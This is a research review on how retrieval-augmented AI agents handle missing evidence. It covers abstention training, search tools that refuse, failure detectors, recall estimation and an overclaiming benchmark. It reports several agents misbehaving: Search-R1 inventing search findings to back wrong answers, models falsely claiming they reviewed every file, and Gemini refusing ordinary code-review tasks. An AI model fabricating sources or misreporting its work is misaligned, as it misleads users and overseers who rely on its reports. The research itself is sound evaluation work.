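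Liu, Yin and colleagues had a similar problem with fixed rewards. Their method, BAPO, gives a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" only if all eight of the agent's attempts at a question were wrong, and mostly withholds that reward until accuracy has stopped improving. The 7B model trained this way averaged about 50.5% accuracy on four question sets, compared with about 51.7% when trained on correctness alone, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to about 57.8%. About 77% of its abstentions were on questions that the correctness-only model also got wrong, and the other 23% or so were on questions that model could answer.

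### Learning from a copy with hints

A reward at the end of a search says little about where the reasoning went wrong. Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KbSD*, try to teach the reasoning itself. They sort training questions by whether the model usually knows the answer from memory and whether the search results support one. This gives four target behaviors:

| | Search results support an answer | Search results do not |
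|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Combine both sources | Answer from memory |
| **Model does not know it** | Rely on the search results | Refuse |

A copy of the model then acts as a teacher. It receives hints that the student does not, including how often the model answers correctly from memory, how good the search results are and the desired behavior. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning without the hints. It also earns rewards for right answers, valid searches and the target behavior, and loses points for refusing a question it should have answered.

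Feng and colleagues report that, with Qwen2.5-7B, their method had an average "unreliability rate" of 41.2% on nine question sets, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method that used the same four categories but no teacher, and 69.3% for Search-R1. But they calculate this rate by subtracting both the score for right answers and the share of refusals from 100%. Every refusal therefore counts as a success, and a model that refused every question would have an unreliability rate of zero.

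They say that refusals stayed low on easier questions, but they do not report refusals and right answers separately. The number of right answers lost is therefore unknown, and the 17-point improvement could include many refusals of questions the model could have answered.

### New questions, but the same Wikipedia

Some of the gains carry over to new questions. Zhang and colleagues did not use HotpotQA in their reinforcement learning, but on that set their agent with a γ of 0.2 gave 219 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, compared with 323 without a reward for abstaining. Right answers rose slightly, from 674 to 684. KbSD's unreliability rate was also lower than the earlier method's on sets outside its training, such as GAIA (41.7% compared with 71.9%), though the problem with counting refusals applies there too.

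Training models to recognize the limits of their memory gives a similar result. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a right answer may be a lucky guess, so labeling questions "known" or "unknown" by a single answer produces misleading examples. The researchers used a classifier on the model's hidden states to keep only the clearest quarter of the examples. After training on trivia this way, Llama 3 8B did better on trivia and on three other question sets than it did when trained with the usual labels. But its combined score for answering and abstaining was 77.1 out of 100 on trivia and only 30.7 on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions. None of these tests involved searching.

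Zhang and colleagues, Liu, Yin and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues all trained and tested their agents on copies of Wikipedia from 2018, so even new test questions did not involve a new corpus. All three used Qwen2.5 models with at most 14 billion parameters. None of them tried private documents, an index with a folder removed or a tool that returns half its rows. Their results don't show whether an agent that learned to abstain on hard Wikipedia questions would also abstain when a company's amendments are missing. The reward in *To Answer or to Abstain* depends on past success and not on what the search returned, so an agent trained with it may have learned which questions tend to be hard for it rather than when evidence is missing.

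Even successful training may not last. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) notes that developers must repeat the training for every new version of a model, that later training for other goals can erode its effects, and that customers often can't apply it to a commercial model. OpenAI's results on missing images are consistent with this erosion, since GPT-5.2 attempted answers far more often than GPT-5.1 had. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* therefore recommends a separate, smaller checker, on the grounds that whether passages answer a question does not depend on which model reads them.

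The choice between answering and abstaining is also too narrow for many gaps. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models on reasoning problems with a missing premise, and prefers asking for the missing fact, or giving an answer that depends on it, to a general refusal. The researchers create the problems by altering complete ones, so they know exactly what is missing. Given the letter that mentions "the notice period as amended", a model trained this way might ask the employee for the amendment, which would be more useful than "I don't know".

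## Search tools that report when they have found nothing

An ordinary search tool returns its best few passages even when none of them is relevant, so a failed search looks like a successful one. Without retraining the model, a developer can change the tool so that when a search has probably failed, it returns a short message instead of passages. Researchers call this message a refusal. Before the model reads anything, separate software decides whether the search failed, whereas the status line described earlier left that judgment to the model. This approach works only if the software can recognize a failed search and the agent acts on the message.

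### Deleting the answer from the index

Chandradevan and colleagues tested how agents react to a refusal. They used 257 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and 300 from HotpotQA. The agents searched an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each agent got every question twice, once with the full index and once after the researchers had removed the articles that held the answer and any other passage that contained it. The tool still returned its usual number of passages, so agents could not detect the gap from a shorter list. A check of all 266,969 passages that agents saw after these deletions found none with the answer, so any right answer came from memory or a guess.

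In the refusal runs, the tool returned a message instead of passages on every search for a deleted answer. Its description didn't mention that it could do this. The main version, an explained refusal, read "No reliable results were found for this query" and added that the index might lack the information.

For three agents (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5), the explained refusal raised average abstention on these questions from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The researchers also tried leaving the tool unchanged and telling agents in the system prompt to answer "unknown" if the results did not support an answer. That raised average abstention only to 32.3%. The table averages the two question sets.

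| Agent | Abstained, ordinary results | Abstained, prompt instruction | Abstained, explained refusal | Wrong, explained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | not tested | 14% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 47% |
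| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 94% |

Haiku did worse than the three-agent average, still answering 37.4% of the Natural Questions items wrongly after an explained refusal. Chandradevan and colleagues also report that accuracy on answerable questions did not change, but that follows from the test's design, because the tool had information about which questions were answerable and never refused those.

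### Agents that answered anyway

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. After a refusal that came with an explanation, they were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%. The scoring looked for an exact match with the expected answer, so the true error rate is probably somewhat lower. About a quarter of Sonnet 5.5's runs apparently ended without a final answer, which the study counts separately from abstention.

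The agents' behavior is partly defensible. The standard prompt asked them to use the search tool and to write "unknown" if they could not answer, but it did not forbid answering from memory. Still, even on public trivia, about half of their answers from memory were wrong.

For these two models, the prompt instruction worked better than the refusal, raising average abstention to 17.3% compared with 3.2%. Using both is an obvious next step, but the published results include that combination only for the two Qwen models, which hardly needed it.

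Search-R1, whose training never rewarded "unknown", responded to the search tool's refusals by searching more and then answering. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning included a supposed finding that was not in its search results. In one run, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius" after four refusals and no passages. A user who read that reasoning would think the answer had a source.

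### How to word a refusal

Chandradevan and colleagues compared five messages. These are the abstention rates for the questions whose answers they had deleted:

| What the tool returned | Average of the two Qwen models and Haiku | Haiku on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual passages | 24.4% | 15.6% |
| A low-confidence warning, then the usual passages | 29.2% | 17.5% |
| An empty list | 79.4% | 25.3% |
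| The bare code "NULL_RESULT" | 79.5% | 25.3% |
| The code with an explanation | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| The same, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 69.6% |

Most of the average gain came from withholding the passages. Returning an empty list with no explanation raised abstention by 55 points, and adding an explanation raised it by only about 4 more. The warning barely helped because the results still included the tempting passages. When agents received ordinary results for these questions, 65% of their wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

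An empty list is riskier when the question is "How many?", as with the people-search service, so a tool that is also used for such questions should explain its empty results.

Haiku needed the advice as well, and an agent could follow both of its suggestions. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) examine the effect of advice that an agent can't follow. They made one tool call fail in simulated tasks and varied the error message that five OpenAI models received. When a login had expired, the models recovered in 82% of runs if the message stated only the cause. Adding a suggestion to run a terminal command, which they couldn't do, cut this to 45%, even though they had a login tool that would have fixed the problem. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%. When the message named the login tool instead of the command, the average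 was 84%.

The same thing happened when a service had received too many requests. Agents recovered in 6% of runs when the message was "Wait before retrying." and in 88% when it also named the call to repeat. So a refusal that says "contact your administrator" might stop an agent that could have searched a second index. In these tests, though, the agent could always fix the problem, and stopping is right when it can't, such as when nobody indexed the amendment.

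### Enforcing a stop

An agent's judgment of its search results could also trigger a refusal. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replaced search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions and asked agents whether each result was useful. The agents called these paragraphs useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents usually kept searching until they had used all eight permitted actions. Each of the five went on to answer at most 7% of questions.

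A stopping rule in the prompt helped only partly. A rule in the surrounding software, which removed the search option after the agent judged five results in a row useless, worked for every model. It raised Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%, averaged over six patterns of working and failing searches.

The test counted only a right answer as success and running out of actions as failure, so it rewarded agents for falling back on memory. When the researchers made Haiku answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. For private documents, the same software could make the model abstain at that point instead. But a real search tends to return passages on the right subject, which are harder to dismiss than an unrelated paragraph.

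### Detecting a miss from the search scores

In the refusal experiment, the tool had information from the start about which answers were missing. A real tool has to infer this, and the easiest evidence to get is the scores it has already computed. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building RAG systems, let developers discard passages that score below a fixed cutoff.

Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested whether the top score can reveal a failed search, using 11 search methods and 28 datasets. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful search has a higher top score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On questions that need logical reasoning, the top score's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.61. A high score means that a passage resembles the question, but a passage can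 resemble the question and still break one of its conditions.

The gap between the first and 25th scores did better, at about 0.61 to 0.65. Suppose a search has a top score of 0.85. If the 25th passage scores 0.60, the best one stands out. If it scores 0.83, the tool has probably found many passages on the subject but none that fits the question especially well.

That is still a weak signal. A model's answers were right 63.5% of the time when it answered all the reasoning questions, and 68.8% of the time when it answered only the half with the largest gaps. Out of 1,000 questions, answering only that half would lose 291 right answers and avoid 209 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

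Combining many statistics works better. In *Your Retriever Already Knows*, Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026) trained a detector on 24 numbers. Most describe how the scores fall down the list, and a few are simple facts such as the length of the question. On 14,514 questions about page images from eight subject areas, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.856 and took 2 milliseconds per question. A language model that read the retrieved pages reached 0.649 and took 6.3 seconds. After failed searches, the language model's average confidence was 0.56, compared with 0.37 for the detector.

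But the detector had trained on labeled questions from each subject area, while the language model had only three worked examples in its prompt. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.706 on a subject area left out of its training. Much of its lead therefore depends on having labeled examples from the subject area being tested.

The project began with a system for the Czech nuclear regulator, whose documents are too sensitive to send to an outside AI company. The team tested it on synthetic questions about 517 pages of regulations, including 100 on topics the pages did not cover. At a confidence cutoff of 0.5, the score detector and the language model would each have missed about 12 of those 100. A detector that used both missed 6 or 7. A topic that is entirely absent leaves the scores unusually flat, which makes it easier to detect than one missing amendment in a folder of contracts.

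A detector tuned on one collection may also rely on the wrong statistic in another. In *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) found that the most useful predictor was question length on one set of linked questions and how concentrated the scores were on another.

### Detectors that read the passages

Other detectors examine the text itself. A relevance model takes the question and one passage at a time and scores how well they match. A judging model assesses whether a passage could support an answer, much like the sufficient-context rater. But a yes-or-no verdict doesn't indicate what an agent should look for next.

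Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, have models name the missing information first:

1. A small model reads the question and the passages five times and states each time what is missing.
2. Software picks the statement most similar in meaning to the others.
3. A larger model rereads the passages to check whether that information is really absent. If it finds the information, the passages count as sufficient.

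The repetition matters because readings of the same passage can differ. One question was how much Metallica earned from their 2004 tour, and the passage said the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. This counted as sufficient in one reading, but another produced the fair objection that the figure might include other income.

The method was more accurate than the sufficient-context rater on questions that call for inference, scoring 78.8% to the rater's 63.9% on a set drawn from BBC articles. On HotpotQA the two were nearly level, at 85.2% and 84.0%. On FaithEval, where the researchers used only passages that lack the answer, the method did much worse, at 57.6% compared with 78.1%. One FaithEval question asks what teachers are at high risk for. The benchmark's creators had deleted a sentence about burnout, but the passage still mentioned occupational stress, and the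 method accepted that as an answer.

Telling the larger model to accept only explicit statements raised the FaithEval score to 90.2%. This is unsurprising, since a detector that rejected everything would score 100%. The strict setting would be better for contracts, where "about two months" should not be accepted as a notice period, but it would also reject more passages that a sensible reader would accept.

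Developers who train their own detector need examples of insufficient evidence, and a detector trained only on easy examples can fail on harder ones. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained models to recognize when the evidence for a scientific claim was not enough. Models trained only on blank or placeholder evidence recognized it perfectly, but never flagged passages that were related to the claim but insufficient. One of these models missed all 54 hard cases that human reviewers had confirmed. The same kind of model, trained on a mixture that included related passages, caught 91.5%. A company that makes examples by deleting amendments should therefore keep whatever the search returns in their place.

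### What a false refusal costs

A detector that triggers more readily catches more misses but also refuses more questions that the index could answer. Chandradevan and colleagues measured both effects by connecting real detectors to the search tool. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, with Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second. A question counts as refused if the detector refused at least one of its searches.

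| Detector | Missing answers refused | Answerable questions refused | Abstention when the answer was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score statistics | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% | 26% / 26% |
| Relevance model, strict limit on false refusals | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% | 29% / 32% |
| Relevance model, looser limit | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% | 45% / 45% |
| Judging model | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% | 54% / 57% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have no answer in the index. At the Natural Questions rates, the score detector refuses 16 of those 100 and about 49 of the other 900, while the judging model refuses 61 and about 256. Switching to the judging model therefore catches 45 more unanswerable questions but adds about 207 false refusals, which is worthwhile only if failing to catch an unanswerable question does more harm than about 4.6 false refusals. If half of all questions had no answer, that threshold would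 be about 0.5. A company therefore needs a rough idea of how often its index lacks an answer before it can choose.

The relevance model with the looser limit offers a much better trade-off. It catches 30 more misses than the score detector, with about 25 more false refusals. The judge catches only 15 more misses than the relevance model, with about 182 more false refusals.

Some false refusals do little damage. With the judge, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable Natural Questions items fell only from 31.5% to 30.4%, although the tool refused 28% of them at least once. The answer was in the index, but it may not have been among the five passages returned, in which case the judge was right that the search had failed. The agent also got most of these questions wrong without the judge.

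Haiku lost more accuracy, falling from 54.0% to 45.3% on HotpotQA, where the judge refused 52% of its answerable questions at least once. Haiku made about six searches per question, compared with one or two for Qwen3-8B, and each search was another chance for a false refusal. The score detector had the same problem. The researchers had used Qwen3-8B's searches to set its cutoff so that it would refuse no more than 5% of answerable questions, but with Haiku it refused 12% to 14%. A developer who changes the agent needs to set the cutoff again.

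### Gaps that still get through

All these detectors assess only the passages that the search returned, so they cannot catch an unrecognizable gap like the missing amendment. Jain and Garimella's method might list "any later amendment" as missing, and the second reading would find none in the passages. But the result would be the same for a company that had never amended its contract.

A version of this limit can be measured in the refusal experiment. In 8% to 24% of the searches for deleted answers, the tool returned exactly what it would have returned from the full index. A detector that examines one search at a time cannot tell from those results whether the source articles are there. The experiment also removed every passage containing the expected answer and left no outdated document in its place, so its abstention rates are weak evidence about cases like the supply agreement.

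A tool can also make matters worse by accurately reporting that it found nothing, as the incomplete record of internet standards did. When Shah and colleagues presented that record's line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 18 of the 24 outdated citations, compared with 6 when the line read "no replacement recorded". GPT-5.5 caught all 24, but Gemma 4 26B caught only 2. With the weaker label, however, GPT-5.5 also wrongly reported that 10 of 48 standards still in force had been replaced, compared with none when the record looked authoritative. For the contract assistant, "no amendment found in the signed-contracts folder" would be safer than "no amendment found", because it leaves open the possibility that an amendment is somewhere else.

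## Estimating how much a search has missed

The detectors in a search tool evaluate one query at a time, but whoever runs the system also needs to know how much it misses overall. The standard measure is *recall*, the share of the relevant documents that a search finds. It is an estimate of r, the chance that a search finds a document that exists. Recall is hard to calculate because it requires the total number of relevant documents, including the ones nobody has seen.

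### Why faithfulness scores miss omissions

Many developers instead track *faithfulness*, which measures whether the retrieved passages support the claims in an answer. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) points out that a faithful answer can still leave out important facts. The contract assistant's "60 days" would score perfectly because the clause says 60 days.

A model can even score well with no evidence. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written from retrieved passages scored 0.89 to 0.90 for faithfulness, and answers written without passages scored 0.978. The scoring software checked for claims that contradicted the context, so it had nothing to flag when the context was empty.

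Faithfulness scores can also penalize honest answers. Mohammadi ran a popular scoring tool, RAGAS, on 20 replies to questions that the reference material only partly covered. Every reply lost marks, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims, and no cutoff separated the good replies from the bad. This may be because no passage supports a sentence like "the material does not cover this."

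### Re:CAP

Re:CAP, the audit method that Joshi and colleagues built, looks for evidence of missed documents without needing a list of every relevant one. It takes a question, the passages the system retrieved and the answer it gave, and then works as follows:

1. A language model lists the topics in the answer.
2. It adds any topics that are in the retrieved passages but not in the answer. The audit then doesn't blame the search for something the answering model left out.
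3. It writes five new questions about related topics that are not on the list. Each must repeat a name, number or date from the original question or answer.
4. The system's own search tool returns up to 50 documents for each new question.
5. A judging model labels each document as a new topic, a new side of a listed topic, redundant, irrelevant or contradictory. The first two labels count as gaps.
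6. The process repeats from step 3 until it finds nothing new, for at most three rounds by default.

Re:CAP lists missed topics with the documents that cover them. In one live example, a user asked why Tyler Technologies' share price had been falling. The original answer covered government budget cuts, disappointing earnings and analysts' downgrades. Re:CAP added the company's plan to buy back shares, an acquisition, and risks such as cyberattacks.

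On MuSiQue, the set of linked questions, Re:CAP found 90.1% of the labeled evidence after examining about 238 documents per question. Taking the first 500 results from the same kind of search found 77.2%. Looking further down one list of results helps less than running a different query, because a document on a neglected topic may rank very low for the original query. But on TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers with hundreds of relevant documents per question, Re:CAP found only 22.1%. Its list can therefore show that a search missed evidence, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

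Joshi and colleagues also removed the labeled evidence from the initial results for 91 questions, and Re:CAP found 98% to 100% of it again. This was an easy test because the evidence was still in the index and the same search tool had just ranked it in the top ten.

The team then audited 200 real queries on each of two live systems, one searching about 123 million passages and the other about 70 million. Re:CAP reported a gap for nearly every query. Three people checked 180 of the documents that the judging model had counted as filling gaps. They found that 73.9% added information the original answer lacked, and the rest were false alarms. Nobody checked the documents the model had rejected, so the number of real gaps it missed is unknown.

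The published *gap rate*, the share of topics that only the extra searches found, needs more caution. For the first system it averages 99.1%, and it is 100% for 189 of the 200 queries, which should mean that none of the topics for those 189 came from the original answers and passages. But the study traces 1,133 of the 5,017 topics to those sources. The other 11 queries could account for at most 550 of them, because the method stops at 50 topics per query, so the two results are inconsistent under the stated definition.

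A warning on almost every query isn't much use, and an omitted detail about a share buyback may not matter to the person who asked. Re:CAP is more useful for comparisons. Joshi and colleagues suggest running it on the same sample of queries before and after a change to the index or search software. On MuSiQue, measured recall varied by less than a percentage point across three identical runs, so a drop of five points would indicate a real problem. An audit makes hundreds of model calls per query. The median cost was about $1.70 on the live systems, though one long query cost $24.86.

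Step 5 is awkward for the contract assistant because the method discards documents labeled "contradictory". If the amendments were in the index, an extra search might well find the one that says 90 days. Since the answer says 60, the judge could then label that amendment contradictory and leave the most important document off the list.

### Testing every part of a corpus

An audit of real queries covers only what people have asked, so it provides little information about amendments if no employee has asked about them yet. In *CoverSynth*, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) instead write test questions from the documents, to reach every region of the corpus.

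A model labels the concepts in each passage, and software groups passages with related concepts into clusters. Another model writes questions from passages in those clusters, prioritizing documents that have few questions so far. Each question comes with quotations that support its answer, and software checks that the quotations appear word for word in the source. CoverSynth also alters some questions so that they can't be answered from the corpus, which makes them similar to knowledge-gap canaries.

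Sharma and colleagues compared their CoverSynth questions with existing test sets for five collections, including company policies, legal files and technical support notes. The existing sets had no questions for 31% to 59% of the clusters, so a system could have failed completely on those clusters without losing a point. The CoverSynth questions covered every cluster in three collections and missed 2% and 18% in the other two.

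The new questions were also harder. On the company policies, every system tested found all the supporting documents for 91% of the human-written questions but only 12% of CoverSynth's. Better coverage is only part of the reason, because each human-written question needed one passage, while many of CoverSynth's needed several. Some of the new questions may also have incomplete evidence, since a strong model given only the supporting quotations answered 70% to 97% of the questions correctly, depending on the collection.

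The gaps a developer can find depend on which copy of the documents the test questions are written from. The MateriApps cleaning rule had deleted the manuals for two software packages, so questions written from the finished index would never have covered them. If the developer had used the original crawled pages instead, some questions would have been about installing those packages, and the search would have failed on them. Questions written from the crawled pages still can't cover a site that the crawler never reached.

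### Tracing a loss to one stage

When an answer omits a document, the document may be missing from the corpus, the search may have missed it, or the model may not have used it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) rules out the first explanation by including every correct source in the corpus. For each of 63 recent papers on machine learning and language technology, a small research agent received the title and abstract as its question and had to write a brief with citations. The documents each paper cited served as the correct sources. The corpus contained all 63 papers and everything they cited, 1,062 documents in all.

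Recall then splits into two factors:

share of correct sources cited = share the search found × share of those that the agent cited

The search found 43.2% of the correct sources, and the agent cited 91% to 93% of the ones it received, or about 40% of all the correct sources. Of every 100 correct sources, the search missed about 57 and the agent left out only 3 or 4.

When Chaganti gave the agent all the correct sources directly, it cited only about 60% of them, which suggests that even a perfect search would not raise recall to above 90%. The agent's loss was small in the first test partly because the search had given it fewer correct sources. Better search would still help, but the agent's failure to cite sources it already has would soon limit the gain.

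The faithfulness score did not reflect any of this. With the longest extracts from each source, it was 0.58 whether the agent worked from search results or from the correct sources. The study used one small model, and authors' reference lists are an imperfect standard because another good brief could cite different papers. A company could run the same kind of test on contracts whose amendments it has already checked by hand.

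### Capture-recapture

Most companies don't have a complete corpus to test with, but they can estimate how much a search missed by comparing it with a second one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one search finds 40 relevant documents and another, independent search finds 30, with 20 in common. The first search found 20 of the second one's 30 documents, so it seems to find about two-thirds of what exists. If its 40 documents are two-thirds of the total, the total is 60:

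estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The searches found 50 different documents, because 20 of the 70 were duplicates. That leaves about 10 unseen. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applies capture-recapture to searches of the medical literature in this way.

The estimate is too low if both searches miss the same kinds of documents. Suppose another 30 relevant documents are scanned pages that neither search can read. The true total is then 90 and 40 documents remain unseen, but the counts of 40, 30 and 20 don't change, so the formula still gives 60. But if one search favors English documents and the other French ones, they will share few results and the estimate will be too high.

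Two queries to the same search tool are therefore a poor choice, because both tend to return passages that resemble the question. Adding a language model may not help much either. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, some by people and some by language models, about which papers belonged in a review. Seven eligible papers each appeared in only one set, and in every case people had produced that set. The number of eligible papers that all nine sets missed is unknown, because nobody checked the papers that every original workflow rejected. If the second search finds only things the first one also found, the formula gives an estimate of zero missing items, whether the first search was complete or the second was just a weaker version of it.

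A related method, Chao's estimator, uses repeated draws from one collection. If most documents turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to estimate from small samples how many valuable documents several sources held. On its first attempt, the agent named capture-recapture as its method but instead scaled up from about 30 documents per source. On a corrected attempt, it made 450 draws from one source and saw 391 different documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice. Chao's formula estimates the number of unseen documents by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. This gives about 1,107 unseen documents, or roughly 1,500 in total. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses such estimates to decide when people reviewing a large collection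 can stop.

### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers use a more direct method in US lawsuits, where each side may have to search millions of files for documents the other side has requested. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over drug prices, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved checking a keyword search by taking a random sample of the *null set*, the documents the search did not return. The share of the null set that is relevant is called *elusion*.

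Suppose a search returns 800 relevant documents and discards 100,000 others. A lawyer reads a random 1,500 of the discarded documents and finds 3 that are relevant, or 0.2%. At that rate, the discarded documents include about 200 relevant ones, so the search found 800 of about 1,000 and its recall is near 80%.

That estimate is rough because it depends on just three documents. At the usual 95% confidence level, the pile could hold about 40 to 580 relevant documents, which puts recall between 58% and 95%. A sample with three relevant documents can give a narrower range for recall if the search found more. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation, Part II*, 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 imply that the search missed 60 to 810. The search had found about 4,000, so its recall is between 83% and 99%.

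A search may have missed relevant documents even if the sample contains none. If the discarded pile held 200 relevant documents, a random sample of 1,500 would include none of them about 5% of the time. A sample with no relevant documents is therefore consistent with up to about 200 missed documents and recall as low as 80%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples can give a misleading impression of perfect recall for this reason.

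A stated margin of error can also mislead. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), lawyers developed "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. But 2% of 100,000 documents is 2,000, more than twice what the search in the example found. The margin is usually much narrower when relevant documents are rare, but it still applies to elusion, not recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately such samples measure recall.

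The sample also has to include every place where a relevant document could end up. In an example from ACEDS, reviewers accept 250,000 documents and reject 750,000, while software leaves another 4 million unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so recall seems to be 76%. Samples of the other two groups then show that only 225,000 of the accepted documents are relevant, and that the reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000. Recall is really about 37%. (The example gives the total number of relevant documents as 530,000, but its figures add up to 605,000.)

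That calculation follows *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order from the same Illinois court. The order required an expert to read 3,000 documents from all three groups without knowing which group each came from. It treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but the assessment also depends on what the missed documents contain. Missing 200 copies of a newsletter does less harm than missing a single decisive amendment.

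Researchers now use similar samples to check language models that screen papers. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) checked 90 papers that a model had confidently rejected and found none that were relevant. With a sample that size, the model could still have been wrong about up to about 4% of the papers it confidently rejected. The review had already added 25 papers after running the same model again on 2,497 rejected ones. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), an engineer who hadn't seen the model's decisions judged 322 records and included 53. The model had excluded 2 of those 53.

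Courts don't always require such checks. In a 2026 case against LinkedIn, the plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates from an AI document review. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the judge refused. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) explains that one side can normally get information about the other's search process only by showing a specific deficiency. That is hard to do without a sample. LinkedIn had also narrowed the files with 25 keyword searches before the AI review, so a sample of only the files the AI rejected would have missed anything the keywords excluded.

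For an AI assistant, the discarded pile is everything in the index that a search did not return. Sampling works if relevant documents are fairly common and the pile is moderately sized. If the index has 123 million passages and a sample of 1,500 contains no relevant ones, the search could still have missed about 246,000. If a pile of 100,000 documents contains a single missed amendment, a sample of 1,500 has only a 1.5% chance of including it.

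### Comparing with an outside list

All these methods cover only documents that a search or sample can reach. Joshi and colleagues say that Re:CAP measures gaps in retrieval, not in the corpus, and the order in the chicken case assumes someone has already established that the collection is complete. If nobody collected the amendments folder, every method could still give a reassuring result. Finding that gap requires a list from outside the system.

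Researchers who review the literature often make such comparisons. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a survey of studies that evaluate language models, searched for papers by keyword. To see what the keywords had missed, the team checked a sample from a pool of another 132,899 records on related subjects in OpenAlex, a large catalog of academic work. The sample implied that about 4,761 papers in the pool belonged in the survey. The original search had found 7,138 in the same subjects and years, or about 60% of the estimated total.

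*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) checked its search against the reference lists of two similar surveys. This measures only *relative recall*, the share of the listed papers that the search found, because the other surveys may have missed papers too. A separate check of the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers, suggested a modest gap in the search's coverage of papers published only there.

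A list of documents known to exist can also help show whether documents are missing from the index or the search is failing to find them. *Optimizing literature search in systematic reviews* recommends looking up known studies individually to see whether a database contains them, then comparing that with what an ordinary search returns. Suppose the legal department's register lists 60 amendments. If looking up each one by its contract number finds none in the index, the folder is missing from the index. If all 60 are there but questions about notice periods return only 45, the fault is in the search.

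The register has to be independent of the index, though. If both came from the same folder of signed contracts, they would match perfectly, and neither would include the amendments.

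## Telling users and overseers what was not read

A log can show that an agent never opened a file, and an outside list can show that a document is missing from the index. But the person relying on an answer usually sees only the agent's own description of its work, such as "I read all 240 files", and has to decide whether to believe it.

### Claims of a complete review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such descriptions with records of what the agents had read. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a set of files containing planted defects and writes a one-page brief.

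| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | Full card numbers stored and returned |
| Review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A permission check that covers only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | An incorrect proof step |
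| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job that reports success while failing |

Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers broke no tools and withheld no files. Even the largest task would have fit in every commercial model's context window (the most text a model can take in at once), filling 76% of the smallest one. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their review.

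To measure which files an agent had read, software first found every line that appeared in only one of the task's files. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool's output, whether the agent had opened the file, searched it or printed it along with others. Seeing only the file's name did not count. This definition is lenient, since one line of a long file is enough. A grading model then compared the agent's final message and report with the list of untouched files.

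| Type of run | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | n/a | 32.4% |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
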